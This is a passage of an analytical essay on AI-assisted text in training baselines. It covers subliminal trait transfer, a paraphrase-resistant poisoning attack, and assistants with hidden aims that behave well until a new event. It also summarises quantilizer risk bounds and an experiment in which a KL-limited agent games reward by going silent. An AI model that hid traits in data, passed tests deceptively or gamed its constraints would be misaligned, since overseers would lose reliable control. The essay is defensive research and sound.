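Filtering and labelling both depend on the danger being something in the text that a reader or detector could in principle find. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and others, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a similar experiment, a misaligned model passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

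The transfer generally failed when the two models had different base models. Cloud and others offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same internal settings, a small enough training step on anything the first writes will move the second's settings towards the first's. The numbers affect the second model because it began as a copy of the first, even though they contain no message about owls that any reader could decode.

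The effect is therefore a smaller threat to a model trained from scratch, because it doesn't start from the same weights as the assistants that helped write its training text. The risk is greater when a developer updates an existing base model with recent text, some of it written with assistants built from the same base. A filter could then miss a harmless-looking paragraph that still affects the model.

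Human editing might weaken the effect. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and others, 2025) traced most of the transfer to a small number of tokens where models with different traits would have written different things. Rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the transfer. A person who rewrites an AI draft replaces many of its tokens, probably including some of those that matter. But people often keep AI drafts almost unchanged, and a few punctuation fixes may leave all the tokens that matter in place.

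*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and others, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on rewording or on different base models. It describes a deliberate attack that uses a stronger version of the effect. The attack worked across models, and it still worked after a different model paraphrased every training example. Human editors might do better than a paraphrasing model, but these experiments didn't test them. Ordinary assistants also aren't designed to plant anything, so the attack is better evidence of what a hostile system could do than of what everyday assisted text does.

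### AI influence through human writers

Hubinger and colleagues think the most serious objection to filtering may be that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants. A filter would correctly leave that text in, and an "unaided" label on it would be accurate.

Weaker systems can have a similar effect without planning to. If most researchers in a field ask an assistant which approach to AI safety looks most promising, and it tends to favour one, the field will produce more work on that approach. A model trained on the papers will then predict more work of that kind, even if the researchers wrote every paper without the assistant's help.

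Filtering hinders a system with limited influence, because it has to persuade a person to write the text for it. This extra step barely hinders a superintelligence that can control what people write. Filtering and labelling therefore offer the least protection against the kind of AI that most worries Hubinger and colleagues.

Better detectors would still miss text in which people put an AI's ideas in their own words, because detectors look for AI wording. To label or remove such text, a developer would have to know which ideas came from an AI, and the writers themselves may not remember.

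## Allowing assistance up to a stated limit

A developer who can't find all the AI help in the training data can instead decide how much to accept. The human baseline would then include some, but not all, of the work that the assisted reading of "human-achievable" allows. The limit could apply to the type of tool, the identity of the assistant, the share of the work it contributed, or the risk it adds. The first three concern how people made the work, so they belong in a prompt or in the labels on training text. A limit on risk restricts how the user picks one output from the many a model might predict.

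### Limits on the type of tool

Such a limit allows software that performs an operation the person chose or checks the person's work, but not software that composes content. A mathematician could use a calculator and a proof checker but not a chatbot. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem would also qualify. This limit requires almost no assumptions about the software's aims, because these tools make no real choices.

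A limit on assistance has to specify what the software may do. A list of approved products isn't enough, because a permitted tool may start to make choices. Some proof software can fill in the steps between two lines that a mathematician has written, which is fairly harmless while she chooses both lines. If a language model runs the search and proposes new lemmas, it is composing part of the argument, but the finished file may look the same. Similarly, a researcher who only uses a search engine may also read an AI summary at the top of the results.

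Even if everyone respects the limit, it excludes most of what people now want from AI, such as drafts, criticism and ideas, so the baseline would be unaided work with faster arithmetic and fewer mistakes.

### Limits on which assistant

Another option is to allow only assistants that people have already studied. For example, a baseline could include papers written with any of three named models, in versions released before 2025 that outside researchers have tested. This makes the simulated assistant much easier to understand, because a user who wonders what it would have recommended can run the real one, ask it the same question many times, and look for a slant.

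The limit fails when the requested work is too good for the named assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of papers that credit an old assistant had help from a newer one, and that the newer one makes a certain result 50 times as likely. If a user asks for that result in a prompt that names the old assistant, there is about an even chance that the predicted paper had help from the newer one.

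Testing also covers only the situations people thought to test. An assistant that gave sound advice on a thousand ordinary research questions might still give bad advice on its first question about how to supervise its successor. And if the assistant is closely related to the predictive model, the model's predictions can feed back into the work it is predicting, however well people have studied the assistant.

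### Limits on the AI's share

A user could also require that a person contributed at least, say, 80% of a work. Counting words is a poor way to measure this, because a person's detailed notes may determine nearly everything in a text that an AI wrote. Xie, Qi and colleagues propose measuring information instead in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026).

In information theory, a text carries more information the less probable it is. Let *y* be the finished text and *x* what the person gave the AI. A language model assigns *y* one probability without seeing *x* and another after seeing it. The information in each case is

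$$I(y) = -\log p(y), \qquad I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The difference between them, *I(x; y)*, is the mutual information, or how much less surprising the text becomes once the model has seen the person's input. The human contribution is this difference as a share of the total:

$$\phi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)} = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

Suppose a paragraph contains 500 bits of information for a model that has seen nothing else, and 100 bits once the model has read the researcher's notes. The notes account for 400 of the 500 bits, so her contribution is 80%.

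Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They had AI models polish a complete human text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The measured human contribution fell as the person supplied less. The pattern held even when they computed the measure with a different model from the one that wrote the text, which matters because companies often don't publish their models' probabilities.

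Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of cases and chose the case in each pair with the greater human contribution. Their majority choice matched the measure in 95.93% of pairs. However, the researchers only included pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The measure therefore separates heavy from light assistance well, but there is less evidence that it could be used to enforce an exact cut-off.

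The human contribution can vary widely, as two real conversations with ChatGPT show. It was 92.86% when a user pasted in a story and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in the second person, and 16.14% when a user asked for a 50-word description of an animal that was half elephant and half mouse.

All of this requires a record of what the person typed. For texts without one, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum a person must have contributed. They assume that an AI would find its own output fairly predictable given the right prompt, and they cap the AI's contribution at about 0.55 units of information per token when measured with Llama-3 and 0.42 with Mixtral. If a 100-token text contains 200 units when measured with Llama-3, the AI can account for at most 55, so a person must have supplied at least 145, or about 73%. These estimates agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

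Under this estimate, whatever the measuring model predicts poorly counts as the person's contribution. Xie and colleagues suggest that one model can measure another's text because language models have learned similar things. A much more capable or unusual AI might have learned different things, so its ideas could count as human. Even with a full record, the measure treats everything in the prompt as the person's own, so someone could raise the score by pasting in another AI's draft.

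More basically, the amount of information an assistant contributes doesn't measure how important the contribution is. Suppose a proof contains 10,000 bits, and the assistant supplied only a 100-bit lemma. The human contributed 99% of the information, but if the theorem depends on the lemma and the lemma is false, the proof fails. In safety research, an assistant might suggest that a system passes a test if it deceives people in fewer than 5% of cases, when the right threshold is 0.5%. The two figures differ by only a few characters, but the choice between them could determine whether somebody releases the system.

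A share limit can also exclude harmless work. An assistant might write 90% of a paper by turning tables of results into sentences that anybody can check. Xie and colleagues don't claim to measure safety, and they warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality. A share limit works as a safety limit only if the harm an assistant can do is roughly proportional to how much it writes, and there is little reason to expect that.

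### Limits on risk

A limit on risk allows any kind of help but restricts how much harm the user should expect. The best-known method is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the idea in its announcement, *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks possible outputs by how good they seem, then chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of a baseline (the top 1% if *q* is 0.01).

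A quantilizer is safer than a system that always takes the highest-ranked output, which may rank first for a bad reason. In MIRI's example, a system with the goal of curing cancer could reduce cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. If people would almost never do this, it has almost no weight in a baseline of human actions, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if it ranks first.

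The guarantee follows from one inequality, which Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves. Suppose *D(x)* is the probability of an output *x* in the baseline and *Q(x)* is its probability after quantilizing. Keeping only the top 1% makes each remaining output at most 100 times as likely as before, and in general

$$Q(x) \le \frac{D(x)}{q}$$

If no output is more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the baseline, expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's, even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. Choosing from the top 10% therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100.

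A user can come close to this by having a predictive model write 100 candidates and keeping the best one, since this makes no text more than 100 times as likely. It takes a lot of compute when *q* is very small. In a discussion of a related idea in Forethought's newsletter, a reply to a reader described training a quantilizer as an open problem.

Carey tested quantilizers on simulated control tasks and a pinball game, with mixed results. Systems that maximised a flawed score found useless tricks, such as leaning forward and falling over when the score rewarded forward lean. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that a real quantilizer has only a sample of human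 behaviour and copies it imperfectly.

The guarantee has two conditions that matter for research. One is that hidden benefits must not offset the harm. If some ordinary actions do great hidden good and others do great hidden damage, the baseline's average may look fine while the top-ranked fraction contains the damage without the good. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only plain imitation guarantees a limit on losses when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions. A user can avoid this problem by counting only the harm, but the baseline may then look much more dangerous.

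The other condition concerns repeated choices, which MIRI lists among the method's weaknesses. If a user builds a paper from ten sections and chooses each from the top 10%, a particular combination of sections can be 10 billion times as likely as in the baseline. Total expected harm still rises by at most a factor of ten if each section does its own separate harm. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under a similar assumption. But sections that are harmless on their own can together mislead a reader.

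### Adding assisted work to the baseline

Taylor's guarantee limits harm relative to the baseline, so it becomes weaker if the baseline includes riskier work. Suppose a share *a* of the baseline is AI-assisted. Let *U* be the expected cost of a piece of unaided work and *S* the expected cost of a piece of assisted work, counting only harm. A random piece from the mixed baseline has an expected cost of (1 − *a*)*U* + *aS*. Quantilizing multiplies this by at most 1/*q*, so

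$$\text{expected cost} \le \frac{(1-a)U + aS}{q}$$

In an invented example, cost is the probability that a piece of work leads to a catastrophe, and 40% of the baseline is assisted. With *U* = 0.000001, *S* = 0.0001 and *q* = 0.01, the bound is about 0.004, or 1 in 250. If the whole baseline were unaided, the bound would be 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Assisted work accounts for more than 98% of the higher figure. To return to 1 in 10,000 with the mixed baseline, the user would have to choose from the top 41% instead of the top 1%. So at the same risk limit, the user can have either excellent unaided work or slightly better than average mixed work. Including assisted work is worthwhile only if it is good enough to make up for selecting so much less strictly.

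These are worst-case figures, because expected harm reaches the bound only if all the harmful work is in the top 1%. That may be close to the truth if a misaligned assistant produces impressive work to gain influence, but it is too pessimistic if the harm comes mostly from careless work that ranks low.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *S*. The table keeps *a* at 40% and *U* at 0.000001.

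| Expected cost of assisted work (*S*) | Bound for the top 10% | Bound for the top 1% | Bound for the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001, the same as unaided work | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.4 | No useful limit |

*S* is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare. To be 95% confident that *S* is below 0.0001, somebody would need to examine about 30,000 independent pieces of assisted work and find no catastrophe. But if the same assistant helped with all of them, the pieces aren't independent. An assistant with a hidden aim might behave well in all 30,000 and cause harm in the next, so for some purposes the whole record counts as a single test.

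A small doubt about the assistant can therefore affect the bound more than anything people have measured. Suppose people estimate *S* at 0.0001, but there is a 1% chance that the assistant has a hidden aim that makes the true value 0.1. The expected value of *S* rises to 0.0011, and the bound for the top 1% rises from 0.004 to 0.044. The estimate for unaided work is also uncertain, but it draws on a much longer record, and people's mistakes don't all come from one source.

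AI assistance weakens another protection that MIRI describes. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its task to a system that maximises the score, even though that is an effective way to get a good result, if such delegation is bizarre relative to its baseline. When people delegate work to AI systems every day, delegation in general is no longer bizarre relative to a baseline drawn from their behaviour. The baseline would have to distinguish systems that are safe to use from those that aren't, which is again a question about the assistant.

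### Staying close to a learned imitation

The calculation assumes that the baseline is what people really do, but a predictive model only estimates this. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how errors in that estimate can undermine a limit. They study a common way of training language models, in which an agent is trained to maximize reward but is penalized for departing from a base model that learned to imitate humans. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour gives, on average, that it came from the agent rather than the base model.

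An agent that stays close to an imitation of people may not stay close to the people themselves. Suppose people never take some disastrous action, but the imitation takes it 1% of the time because it can't rule out that people would. The imitation is still a good approximation by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but takes the disastrous action 1% of the time.

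The danger is greatest in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any such hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward by whatever means work best. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two. The second takes slightly longer to describe, so it gets less weight, but not zero.

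If the extra description takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Once the new event occurs, an agent can behave as the second hypothesis predicts, and it incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, however long it continues. The penalty is small because the pursuit of a simple reward can be described in few words, even when the resulting behaviour is catastrophic.

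More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also looked for the effect in a real but now old model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's part and was also the base model for the teacher. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. An agent that always did something Mixtral does in one conversation out of 22,026 would use 10 nats.

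With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. This led the student to send empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because Mixtral also predicts more silences once a conversation contains several. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

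Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent differed more from real teachers than from the imitation of them. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, even though they spread the same budget over more words, so a limit should cover the whole conversation rather than each word.

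The experiment is moderate evidence for the theory. It showed that an agent can use a small budget to push a real model into behaviour that people rarely show. But the ideal imitator is impossible to build, and the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple, because silence was simple for other reasons.

The argument also matters for quantilizers, which limit harm relative to the learned baseline. *U* and *S* should therefore be the expected costs of what the model predicts people would do. In familiar situations, these may be close to the true costs. But if a user asks for several years of future research, the model has to predict what people would do in situations nobody has been in, and it may assign some probability to things they would never do.

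The same reasoning applies to AI assistants, which Cohen and colleagues don't discuss. Any record of good behaviour is equally consistent with an assistant that is always helpful and one that is helpful only until some new event occurs. Neither a model that predicts assisted work nor a person who estimates *S* from the record can rule out the second possibility.

One proposal is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses give one action probabilities of 60%, 50% and 70%, a second action 40%, 50% and 25%, and a third 0%, 0% and 5%. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time, takes the second 25% of the time, and never takes the third. It asks a person for help the remaining 25% of the time.

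If the true description of the human is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the human does. Staying close to the imitator is then at least as strict as staying close to the human. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that requests for help become rare over time, but they had no practical way to build such a system. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

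A cautious imitator would correct errors in the model's predictions of people, but it wouldn't remove harmful things that people really do. If the demonstrators use AI assistants and pass on bad advice one time in a thousand, the imitator may pass it on just as often. It would therefore work best when the demonstrators work without AI, or with an assistant whose influence people already understand.

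### Comparing the limits

The limits differ in what an outsider could check, how much help they allow, and how much they require users to know about the assistant.

| Limit | Can anyone check it? | What it permits | What it assumes about the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of tool | Yes, if somebody monitors the work, but rarely from the finished text | Calculation, checking and looking things up | Very little, provided the tool can't choose content |
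| Identity and date | Partly, from records of which model ran | Any help that a studied assistant can give | It behaves in new situations as it did in tests |
| Share contributed | Roughly, with a record of what the person typed | Polishing of human text, and small contributions of any kind | Small contributions do little harm |
| Risk added | The selection is easy to check, but the expected costs are not | Any help, if its estimated cost is low enough | People can estimate its average harm, including rare disasters |

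The share limit is the least useful for safety, even though it can be measured most precisely, because it can allow the false lemma and exclude the harmless summary of results. It may still help developers label training text, since a high AI share is a reason to look more closely at what the AI decided.

Limits on identity and risk work better together. A risk limit needs an estimate of *S*, and people can estimate it much better for a few fixed assistants than for every assistant a model might predict. A tool limit could cover the steps that everything else depends on. For example, an approved assistant could draft a proof, but a person would have to state the theorem and a proof checker would have to confirm each lemma. This combination would suit work that familiar assistants can already help with. For more ambitious research, the model would have to predict an assistant outside the approved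 list, and nobody would have measured that assistant's *S*.
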